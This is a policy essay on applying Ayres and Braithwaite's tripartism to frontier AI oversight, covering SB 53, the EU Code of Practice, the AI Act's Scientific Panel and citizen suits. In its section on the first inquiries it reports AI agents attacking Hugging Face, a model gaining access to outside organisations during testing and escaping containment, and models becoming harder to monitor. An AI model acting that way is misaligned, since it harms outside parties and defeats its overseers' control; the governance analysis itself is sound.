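In a public consultation, anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but commenters do not see the regulator's confidential files, attend its meetings with individual firms or gain a right to enforce the final rule. The outsiders who helped draft the EU's Code of Practice had more influence than ordinary commenters, but it was not their role to decide whether a particular developer had complied with it.

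The word "tripartism" more often refers to bargaining between governments, employers and trade unions, as in the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Unions have a real seat in these talks, which usually concern labour policy, but it does not give them access to an inspector's file on a company or the right to prosecute it. Ayres and Braithwaite also distinguish their idea from corporatism, in which the state gives a few organisations a monopoly on representing their sectors. They want to include consumers, environmentalists and others, and to let rival groups compete for the seat.

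Multistakeholder forums bring companies, governments and civil society together to discuss a problem or agree on principles, but decisions about enforcement happen elsewhere. Civil society representatives usually have neither the regulator's information nor standing to enforce what the forum agrees.

An auditor hired by a firm may see more than the regulator does, but the firm decides what the auditor can look at and whether to rehire it. An auditor has no right to join the regulator's negotiations or sue over what it finds, and a confidentiality agreement may stop it from telling anyone else.

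Some American laws, such as the False Claims Act, let a private person sue on the government's behalf. People have used that Act to bring many cases against defence contractors suspected of fraud. Ayres and Braithwaite cite such suits as a model for a public interest group's standing. But the person who sues has no general right to the government's information or to a seat in its negotiations with the contractor.

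*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme that might look closer to tripartism. Governments would license private bodies to oversee frontier AI developers, and developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met a higher standard of care would be protected from tort claims (suits for compensation) over customers' misuse of its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

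These private bodies could know a great deal about developers, but they would be doing the regulator's job. A developer could try to capture them as it could a government agency, and competition for its business might make them lenient. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. To make the scheme tripartite, a public interest group would still need access to the private body's information, a seat in its talks with developers and the right to act when the private body did not. The protection from tort claims would make the scheme less tripartite, because it would limit what people harmed by misuse could do in court.

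### Which rights the watchers of AI developers have

In California, full tripartism would let an outside group read a developer's incident reports, which the state now keeps confidential. The group could also join the meetings where officials and the developer discuss what to fix, and it could sue under SB 53 if the Attorney General did not.

The right to information would be the hardest to transfer from factories to frontier AI. A company can post a factory inspection report on a noticeboard, but a regulator's file on a frontier model might contain details that would help someone bypass its safeguards or steal the model. Governments could restrict such material to a few vetted representatives, but the group's other members would then find it harder to judge whether those representatives were doing their job.

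In the table, "seat" means a place in a regulator's dealings with a developer, except that a trustee's seat is inside the company. "Standing" means a right to enforce the laws on frontier AI, and "limited" means the watcher can sue only on other grounds. The last column gives the usual source of funding.

| Watcher | Information | Seat | Standing | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rater | Published | None | None | Donations |
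| Independent evaluator | Granted | None | None | Mixed |
| Whistleblower | Internal | None | Limited | Personal |
| Advocacy group | Published | Consultative | Limited | Donations |
| EU Scientific Panel | Indirect | Advisory | None | Public |
| Company trustee | Internal | Internal | None | Company |

Splitting the rights among different watchers is not enough. An employee may know that a developer skipped a safety test, and an advocacy group may be willing to sue over it. But if the employee cannot safely tell the group, or the law gives the group no standing to sue, neither can act as the safety representative could on the unguarded press.

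## Which groups should speak for the public, and who keeps them honest

Lawmakers who gave an outside group all three rights would also have to choose the group. Workers in a factory can elect a representative, but nobody holds elections among all the people a frontier model might harm. Ayres and Braithwaite do not think lawmakers can identify the group that truly represents the public interest, because no objective test separates public interests from private ones. People tend to notice a public problem when it affects them, and most lobbyists present their cause as good for everyone.

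Ayres and Braithwaite advise choosing, field by field, the group best able to fight for the interest that a particular law protects. The group may have selfish reasons. Car rental companies might be the best defenders of a law on the quality of cars, and flour millers might be the best critics of a cosy arrangement that keeps the price of wheat high. Ayres and Braithwaite assume that most laws regulating business have a suitable group, since such a law would probably never have passed unless someone had pushed for it.

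### Candidates for frontier AI

Which group should speak for the public depends on what the law protects. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, so an organisation that works on catastrophic risk would be the natural choice in California. It would contest whether a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are good enough and whether a model should be released. The EU AI Act also covers fundamental rights. Civil rights groups know more about those, and would contest discrimination and surveillance.

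Catastrophic-risk organisations and civil rights groups can want different things from the same negotiation. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice separated "systemic" risks, such as nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight, from a weaker category that developers only had to consider. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination to the weaker category. Google and Microsoft had both asked for this in identical wording, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. A catastrophic-risk organisation holding the only seat might have accepted that change in return for stricter tests of the risks it cares about most, while a civil rights group might have accepted weaker tests of those risks to keep discrimination in the systemic category.

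Trade unions would contest the use of AI to replace and monitor workers, and could also defend a developer's own employees. But a union may object to a model because it does a job well, which is not a danger SB 53 covers. Unions also sometimes side with employers. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how Australian car workers' unions and manufacturers worked together to keep tariffs high at consumers' expense. Unions whose members build data centres might form a similar alliance with AI developers.

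Consumer groups would object to misleading claims and unreliable products. Child-safety groups would object to harmful conversations with children, and might want developers to check users' ages and monitor their messages. Privacy campaigners would probably oppose both measures.

Businesses that build products on frontier models are the closest match to the car rental companies. They use the models every day and suffer when a developer conceals a flaw. They also have a reason to resist developers who want to shift risk assessment onto them, which Corporate Europe Observatory calls a long-standing aim of big technology companies. But they want better models quickly and cheaply, so they would be a poor choice to argue for delaying a release.

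Victims of an incident know what went wrong and have a strong motive to pursue it, but they may have other interests too. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in 2026, had reportedly been invited to private workshops for model developers during the drafting of the Code. A law meant to prevent catastrophes also cannot depend on victims coming forward, because they can do so only after the harm.

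A model released in California may harm people in other countries, who have no vote there. Future people cannot vote anywhere, complain, or dismiss a spokesperson who misrepresents them. Anyone who speaks for them is self-appointed and has to weigh their interests against those of people alive now, who might benefit from new medicines sooner if AI progresses faster.

### How to choose

Letting officials choose the group creates a legitimacy problem. Ayres and Braithwaite mention two remedies that other scholars have proposed. Political parties could say in their election platforms which groups they would give seats to and on what conditions. Or the state could give every citizen a voucher for public money to pass on to a group, and favour the groups that collected the most. Ayres and Braithwaite's own rule is that a democratic state should deny power to groups that are not democratically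 constituted, and should be ready to move the seat from a group that is losing support to one that is gaining it.

For frontier AI, the groups with the most public support may not be the most competent. Vouchers would probably go to well-known organisations concerned with children or jobs rather than to a small one that can read a technical evaluation. The European Commission avoids this problem by choosing the members of its Scientific Panel for expertise and independence, but the public has no say in the selection.

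A council of public interest groups looks like the best compromise. It could elect one representative for each law, who would serve a fixed term and have enough technical staff to follow the evidence. Civil rights and catastrophic-risk groups could then settle their trade-offs among themselves before a developer could play them against each other. The risk is that the council elects the candidate its members find least objectionable.

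### Contestable guardianship

A public interest group can sell out just as a regulator can. Appointing someone to watch the group doesn't solve the problem, because that person would need watching too. Ayres and Braithwaite take their answer from the economic theory of contestable markets, which holds that a company with few competitors still keeps its prices down if a new rival could easily enter the market. In the same way, a group's leaders should behave well if rivals could easily expose and replace them.

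A group's ability to make trouble can influence even committees it doesn't sit on. In the early 1980s Braithwaite ran the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which had the resources to sit on only about fifty of the committees that wrote product standards. It declined many other invitations "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes. The standards body therefore had reason to consider consumers on those committees too, because the federation could find out what was happening and make trouble.

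For this to work, every member of many different groups must be able to find out what deals the regulator has made. Leaders must face real challengers, and new groups must be able to form. Most people need not take part. Only a few members of the consumer federation, including former representatives, read the reports that its representatives wrote, but that was enough for members to remove a representative occasionally. The economic comparison deserves only limited confidence, because Ayres and Braithwaite concede that few real markets are contestable and that several studies rejected the theory for American airline routes, once a favourite example.

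In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) set out similar conditions for AI companies. The public must be able to organise, power must be divided, and people must have sources of information that the company does not control. They find that groups struggle to challenge how companies use AI because they lack money, technical expertise and established ways to raise objections.

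Many organisations that work on catastrophic risk also lack the democratic part of contestable guardianship. They are charities or think tanks with a board, staff and a few large donors, but no members who could vote the leaders out. A donor can remove a leader by threatening to withdraw money, but the donor is accountable to nobody for how the group represents the public. Anyone may found a rival organisation, but it may have to ask the same donors for money.

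Shared donors also weaken the case for having several groups act as guardians. In the capture game, each extra group makes cheating harder because the firm must win it over separately. If two groups depend on one donor, a developer that wins over the donor may also win over both groups, so having two adds little protection. A donor with shares in the developer would be even easier to win over.

A donor-funded group is not necessarily wrong or captured. A donor with strong convictions might be harder to win over than a government agency, and a union's members may have jobs to protect. But a donor-funded group lacks the usual remedy for a bad leader, which is a vote by the members. It could partly make up for this by publishing who funds it and what it argued for in each negotiation. Having rivals with different funders would also help. Public funding would make the group less dependent on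 donors but could make it dependent on the state.

### Rational, captured, tempted and zealous groups

Of the four kinds of group that Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish, a rational one plays tit for tat, as a good regulator would, and goes to court if the regulator lets a firm cheat. A captured group lets the cheating pass because the firm has won over both the group and the regulator.

A tempted group is strict with a firm that has complied because this raises the group's payoff, from 4 to 5 in the worked example of capture. A zealous group is strict with such a firm even when this damages the group's own cause. An environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory, and a union leader can win votes with a glorious but losing fight. An AI group whose donors reward public battles would face the same pressure. Other leaders pick fights to serve an outside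 interest, such as a political party in which they hope to make a career.

Businesses worry about zealots. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups produces many of them. An excluded group lacks the information to play tit for tat. It also has no concrete results to show its supporters, so its leaders offer symbolic victories, such as a new law that nobody enforces. And a weak group may not survive long enough to benefit from cooperation, so it takes what it can now. A group with real power would have something to lose by being unreasonable, and a zealot who went to court would still have to convince a judge.

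The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The main examples are the Australian and Swedish trade union confederations, which were powerful and usually preferred negotiated gains to symbolic fights. The evidence about the Australian leaders comes from one author, who watched them for four years on a government advisory council. Powerful unions may also differ from other groups in ways unrelated to being included.

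*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 essay on the book in *Critical Review*, objects more broadly that the book does not take the subtle and varied influences of interest groups seriously enough, and that its proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better. The choice of group is one place where this objection is strong. If the seat carries real power, companies will lobby over who gets it, and might fund a friendly group to compete for it. Contestable guardianship requires that new groups can enter easily, which also makes it easier for a company-funded group to compete. Rivals could expose such a group only if they could find out who was paying for it.

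The deferential worker representatives on American safety committees suggest that weakness is more common than zealotry, and Ayres and Braithwaite also cite research on Australian safety representatives that points the same way. They see little prospect of consumer representatives matching industry's technical experts on committees that write product standards. These studies are few and all come from outside AI, but they suggest that lawmakers should worry at least as much about giving a group too little support as about giving it too much power.

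### When an excessive demand helps

The earlier pollution example showed how a group can bring the result closer to the legal standard by asking for more than the law requires. How much more it can ask for before it does harm depends on how the demands are combined. Let *f* be the amount by which the firm's offer falls short of the standard, and *g* the amount by which the group's demand exceeds it. The regulator asks for exactly what the law requires, so if it splits the difference with the firm, the result falls short by *f*/2.

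If a group with equal power joins and the result is the midpoint between the highest and lowest demands, the result lies (*g* − *f*)/2 above the standard, or (*f* − *g*)/2 below it if *g* is smaller than *f*. This is further from the standard than before only if (*g* − *f*)/2 is greater than *f*/2, which means *g* > 2*f*. Ayres and Braithwaite give *g* = 2*f* as the break-even point.

The midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest demands, so it leaves out the regulator's. If all three positions count equally, the result is their average, which is (*g* − *f*)/3 above the standard. The group then does harm only if (*g* − *f*)/3 is greater than *f*/2, or *g* > 2.5*f*. The table applies both methods to the pollution example, where the legal standard was 100 tons and *f* was 40.

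| Group's demand (tons) | Midpoint of highest and lowest | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| No group | 80 | 80 |
| 130 | 95 | 96.7 |
| 140 | 100 | 100 |
| 180 | 120 | 113.3 |
| 200 | 130 | 120 |

The assumption of equal power overstates the group's influence. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. If the group's position counts for only a quarter as much as the firm's or the regulator's, a demand for 130 tons moves the average from 80 to just 85.6. The group would have to ask for 260 to bring the average up to the legal standard, so weakness alone can make a reasonable group sound extreme.

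Expecting to end up at an average also gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Courts limit this to some extent, since a firm can appeal if the regulator demands more than the law allows. The calculation also needs a fixed standard, like the 100 tons, and frontier AI laws often lack one. Under SB 53, the developer writes much of the standard itself in its safety framework.

### Who took part in drafting the Code of Practice

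The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice illustrates how much influence different groups have when a standard is being negotiated, though it tests representation rather than full tripartism. The European Commission received almost 430 submissions in an initial consultation, then opened the drafting to companies, civil society, academics and independent experts. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, and participants in online working groups could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks.

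*Democracy and Electoral Processes*, a statement from EPD, a European network of democracy organisations, reports that only 11% of participants represented civil society organisations, while nearly half came from industry. It does not explain how the figures were obtained. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

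Both descriptions could be true, because "industry" includes many companies that do not develop models. But access mattered more than numbers. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory found that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees, while about 350 other organisations could not attend. Those organisations joined large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular.

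The European Commission had promised to give all participants the minutes of the developers' workshops, but the investigation's sources said it did not. Civil society got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials said that only minor changes were still possible. Participants also had trouble finding allies. A representative of European writers asked for a full list of participants, did not receive it, and wrote down the names she saw on screen. A researcher later filed a formal request through AsktheEU to find out which civil society groups had taken part, which people need to know if guardianship is to be contestable.

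Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence and relied partly on anonymous sources, so its account of motives deserves some caution. But the European Commission's own announcements confirm the basic difference in access. When the Commission published the third draft in March 2025, it was still only planning extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models.

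Developers also had a stronger threat than anyone else, because the Code is voluntary and would have achieved little if the main developers had refused to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. The civil society groups looked much more weak than zealous. When Reporters Without Borders walked out in protest, the drafting went on without it. Some other groups disliked the process but stayed because they feared that leaving would produce an even weaker text.

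In March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had led its work on the AI Act, told the Commission that drafts of the Code were watering down the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The bargaining calculation predicts this when the firms' side has more power. But IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups complained the Code was too restrictive, and there is no agreed measure of what the Act required.

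Civil society got some of what it wanted. The final text mentions democratic processes and harmful manipulation, which EPD welcomed, although it found the wording too vague. The companies that signed the Code have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently. Tripartism would give a public interest group a seat in discussions of this kind, about how rules apply to particular companies.

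### Asking the public directly

Another approach is to consult ordinary people instead of organised groups. Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies, OpenAI has funded research on democratic ways to govern AI, and Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, as Cohen and Suzor describe. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) report in *Civil Society* that two public consultations before the 2025 AI summit in Paris drew more than 11,000 contributions from around the world. These consultations can reach people who belong to no campaign group or live in countries with little influence over developers.

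Exercises that gather public input give the public much less control than the word "democratic" suggests. When a company runs the exercise, it chooses the question and decides what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with people working in AI which suggest that companies mostly ask for quick opinions on narrow points and seldom involve the public in deciding what to build. A majority vote can also miss a harm that falls on a minority. Once the exercise is over, the participants have no role in checking whether the company followed their recommendations.

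A citizens' assembly might be more useful for choosing a public interest group than for serving in place of one. Its members could question the candidate groups about their expertise, their donors and the people they claim to speak for. A few years later, a new assembly could decide whether the chosen group should keep its seat.

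## Advisory seats and formal alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives outsiders some official roles, but it gives no public interest group the kind of seat that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. A Scientific Panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office about a model, an Advisory Forum lets companies and civil society advise the European Commission, and some outsiders can file complaints.

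### The qualified alert

The text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, allows the panel to send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, which puts its developer under the Act's heavier duties. Frontier models usually exceed the threshold, so an alert about one would normally have to identify a concrete risk.

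An alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It can include evidence that members gathered themselves.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. At least a simple majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask the developer for documents and information (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92) or request measures, including withdrawal of the model from the market (Article 93). Article 94 gives the developer procedural rights. Before it acts, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. But under Article 90, the Commission "may" use these powers but doesn't have to. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

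An alert could lead to a much deeper inspection than the panel could carry out itself. Detailed rules on evaluations have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to the law firm CMS, the draft of those rules allowed the Commission to demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it.

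### Asking for a developer's documents

The panel cannot demand information from a developer, but it can ask the Commission to do so. The request must come from a rapporteur, a member whom officials have appointed to lead a task. At least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the material and that the request covers only what the task requires. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and can refuse it.

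If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may read them, for a limited time and for the stated purpose. The other members would have to vote on an alert without seeing the documents. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation does not guarantee them a rapporteur, so they may have no way to request documents that would support it.

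The AI Office must give the panel its reasons when it refuses a request for documents, and it must regularly report these decisions to the AI Board. The regulation has no similar rule for closed alerts, even though an alert needs more votes than a request and concerns a more urgent problem.

### Who sits on the panel

The 60 members were appointed on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, can have up to three nationals on the panel and should have at least one if a suitable person applies. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of these countries, regardless of where they work. On the Commission's list, 49 of the 60 are, one more than the minimum. Hjalmar Wijk, for example, counts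 as Swedish but works for METR, which is based in California.

Members serve in a personal capacity, and most work in academia. They promise to act in the public interest and not to disclose confidential information. The Commission publishes their declarations of interests, which must also cover relevant interests of close relatives. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

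Several members work for evaluators that rely on developers for access. Wijk co-wrote METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, for which OpenAI provided access to the agents' logs. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, another evaluator that has tested models for OpenAI. Few people outside the developers know frontier models as well as these evaluators' staff, and a panel without them might miss a warning sign. But their employers' need for continued access gives them a reason to avoid confronting developers. The rule on contracts covers a member's own relationship with a developer but does not mention the employer's, and disclosing that tie in a declaration of interests does not remove it.

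Developers might have the opposite worry about members from campaigning organisations. Mantas Mazeika, for example, works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Former employees of providers are another possible concern, because the ban on working for a provider covers only the term of office. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

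A few members with such ties could not pass an alert by themselves, but they could have a lot of influence, because colleagues who have never tested a frontier model are likely to defer to those who have. The Commission considers conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, while the panel's rules of procedure govern voting. A sensible compromise would let members give evidence about a developer their employer works with, but not lead the inquiry or vote on the alert.

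### The Advisory Forum and the right to complain

Civil society groups have seats on the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel. Other members come from universities and industry, including small companies. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the European standards bodies. Under Article 67 of the Act, the Forum can write opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. It cannot issue an alert or request a developer's documents.

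The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the Forum elected two co-chairs at that meeting, on 16 November 2026. One, from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views, and the other, from a Portuguese data analytics company, represents commercial views. This gives civil society a more equal position than it had during the drafting of the Code of Practice. But the AI Office proposed the discussion topics, AI companions and AI agents, and the Forum has no right to see the AI Office's files on any developer.

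Anyone, including a public interest group, can complain about a suspected breach of the Act under Article 85. The complaint goes to a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products are safe and legal. The authority must take the complaint into account, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The authority can ask the Commission to act on a complaint about a frontier model, but does not have to.

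Article 89 is more direct, but only "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, can use it. They can complain about the model's developer if they set out the facts and the rule they think it broke. They may hesitate to complain because they need the developer to keep supplying them. Public interest groups cannot use this procedure, and neither can a company that was attacked by a model but does not build on it.

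Neither article gives complainants access to the file or a right to make the Commission act. Collective court actions and the AI Office's whistleblower channel have their own rules. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked the Commission to better protect third parties who give it information, although that draft concerns AI systems rather than the models behind them.

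### The first inquiries

The Commission had planned to rely on qualified alerts from August 2025 until it gained full enforcement powers a year later, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But the panel did not exist for the first ten months of that period.

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had got out of control. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already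 volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about losing control of models, attended by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. The panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what the company changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). When the panel met again on 23 November, the AI Office briefed it on enforcement,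 and members planned work on topics including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

The panel achieved this influence without a qualified alert. As of early December 2026, there is no public record that it has issued one, and the Commission's accounts of its meetings mention none. The panel could have issued an unpublished alert, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents that officials must publish. Officials must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential material, but it is unclear whether an alert would count as either an opinion or a recommendation.

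Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this places both incidents outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess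 and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though lawmakers probably did not have escapes from a sandbox in mind.

The exclusion applies only before a model is on the market, so the timing may matter a great deal. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the AI Office could do little about what happens inside a company before release, and an alert about an unreleased model would probably fail too, however dangerous the model was.

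### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a model already on the market helps unskilled users break into hospital networks across Europe. A security researcher publishes examples, and three members of the panel suspect the developer's own tests missed the problem.

The published examples might be enough for an alert, which requires only a reason to suspect a risk. To find out what the developer knew, the members would need its test results, and to get those they would need a rapporteur, 20 supporters and the AI Office's consent. Three members can also ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outside groups and companies, but the regulation does not require the developer to attend. The members would draft the alert without pay, because the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

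The vote could be another obstacle, because an alert needs a majority of the whole panel. If 45 members vote and 28 of them (62%) support the alert, it still fails. The panel's rules can include a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object count as agreeing. If the panel could use this procedure for alerts, a majority would be much easier to reach.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide on an alert, starting when the alert is complete. If it asked for more information on the fourteenth day and the members took ten days to reply, it would get another two weeks, and its decision could come 38 days after the original alert. The regulation does not limit how often it can ask. A staff shortage could cause such delays even if the AI Office had not been captured. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

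If the AI Office closed the alert, the panel could not appeal under the regulation. Members could collect more evidence and vote on a new alert, but they could not publish anything confidential. If the AI Office decided to act, it would appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. It would probably ask the developer for documents before evaluating the model, and the regulation sets no deadline for completing either step. For a model on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Hospitals could remain exposed throughout, unless the developer fixed the problem voluntarily.

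### How close this comes to tripartism

The table shows what each outsider can get under these procedures.

| Outsider | Information about a developer | Part in the AI Office's work | Power to start enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Documents, if the AI Office agrees | Advises on inquiries and measures | Can force a decision on an alert, but not action |
| Advisory Forum | General updates | Advises on request | None |
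| Company building on a model | No right | None | Can complain to the AI Office |
| Public interest group | No right | Only through a Forum seat | Can complain to a national authority |

The panel has a partial right to information. It also has only part of a seat at the negotiating table, because its members can influence what the AI Office asks and does but have no right to join its negotiations with a developer. They have no standing, since the Act does not let them sue a developer or order it to do anything.

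This makes the panel a weak defence against capture. A developer that had won over the AI Office would not need to win over the panel, because the AI Office could close any alert. Officials also provide the panel's secretariat and must agree to its rules of procedure, and the Commission decides which members serve another term. The panel is much more useful when officials want to enforce the law but lack technical knowledge, as its contribution to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic suggests.

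The Commission could make the AI Office easier to hold to account by publishing a summary of each alert and the reasons for closing it. Public interest groups could then tell whether officials were ignoring warnings, even without seeing the confidential evidence. For now they have to apply pressure from outside. In November 2026 three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties under the Act depend on what developers declare about themselves.

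## The right to sue over frontier AI safety

The EU's Scientific Panel can ask officials to act against a dangerous model, but it cannot take the matter to court. To do that, a person or group needs standing, the legal right to bring a matter before a court and have it decided. Lawmakers can also create a private right of action, which lets someone other than the government sue over a violation of a particular law. A person who uses such a right on the public's behalf, rather than to recover a personal loss, brings a citizen suit.

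An ordinary injury claim, by contrast, can be brought only after someone has suffered harm, but it can succeed even if the company broke no safety law. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, for example, which began in Los Angeles in November 2025, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of a 23-year-old user, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). People can usually complain to an authority before anyone is injured, but the authority decides whether to act.

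### Citizen suits against polluters

American environmental law has some of the best-developed citizen suits. Under the Clean Water Act, people whose interests a polluter harms can sue it in federal court if it is still violating the Act. They must first notify the polluter, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency, then wait 60 days to give the polluter time to comply and officials time to act. If officials are already "diligently prosecuting" the violation in court, citizens cannot start their own suit, though they can join a federal one.

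If citizens win, the court can order the polluter to stop and to pay civil penalties, which in 2025 could reach about $68,000 a day for each violation. At that rate a factory that broke one limit for 15 days could owe more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The penalties go to the US Treasury, but the judge can also make the polluter pay the citizens' legal and expert costs. Citizens also have good information, because polluters must measure their own discharges and file reports that anyone can compare with the legal limits.

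*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2000, is an example of how this can defeat a lenient deal. Laidlaw, a waste company in South Carolina, exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When environmental groups gave notice that they would sue, the company asked the state to sue first. Laidlaw's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could go to court. A federal judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution and eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800, less than the roughly $1.1 million that the judge thought Laidlaw had saved by not complying.

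There is less evidence on what citizen suits achieve overall. In a 2010 study of Clean Water Act enforcement, the economists Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack found that private suits led officials to inspect less but impose more sanctions. Officials seem to have left some monitoring to citizens. The finding supports part of the case for tripartism, but it is evidence about officials' behaviour, and fewer inspections could let some pollution go unnoticed.

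### Why a future catastrophe is a poor fit for federal courts

A federal law that lets people sue does not guarantee them a hearing, because the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. Members of Defenders of Wildlife, an environmental group, had visited the habitats of endangered animals abroad and hoped to return, but they had no definite plans. The court found their hopes too vague to show an imminent injury and rejected the suit, even though Congress had allowed anyone to sue.

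*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made the test stricter. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, but had sent only 1,853 of the reports to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that those 1,853 people could sue for damages over the false reports but the others could not, because a mistake in a file that nobody had seen was not a concrete harm. People can still seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) over a risk of future harm if the risk is imminent and substantial.

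A breach of a new law can count as a concrete injury if it resembles a harm that courts have long recognised. Authors sued Meta in the US District Court for the Northern District of California for removing copyright information from their work. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* accepted that this was close enough to interfering with property. It is harder to find a long-recognised harm that resembles skipping a safety test.

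Courts have sometimes accepted small risks as grounds to sue. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule allowing some continued use of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Estimates of each person's extra lifetime risk of skin cancer ranged from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000. Since the group had nearly 500,000 members, the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the rule.

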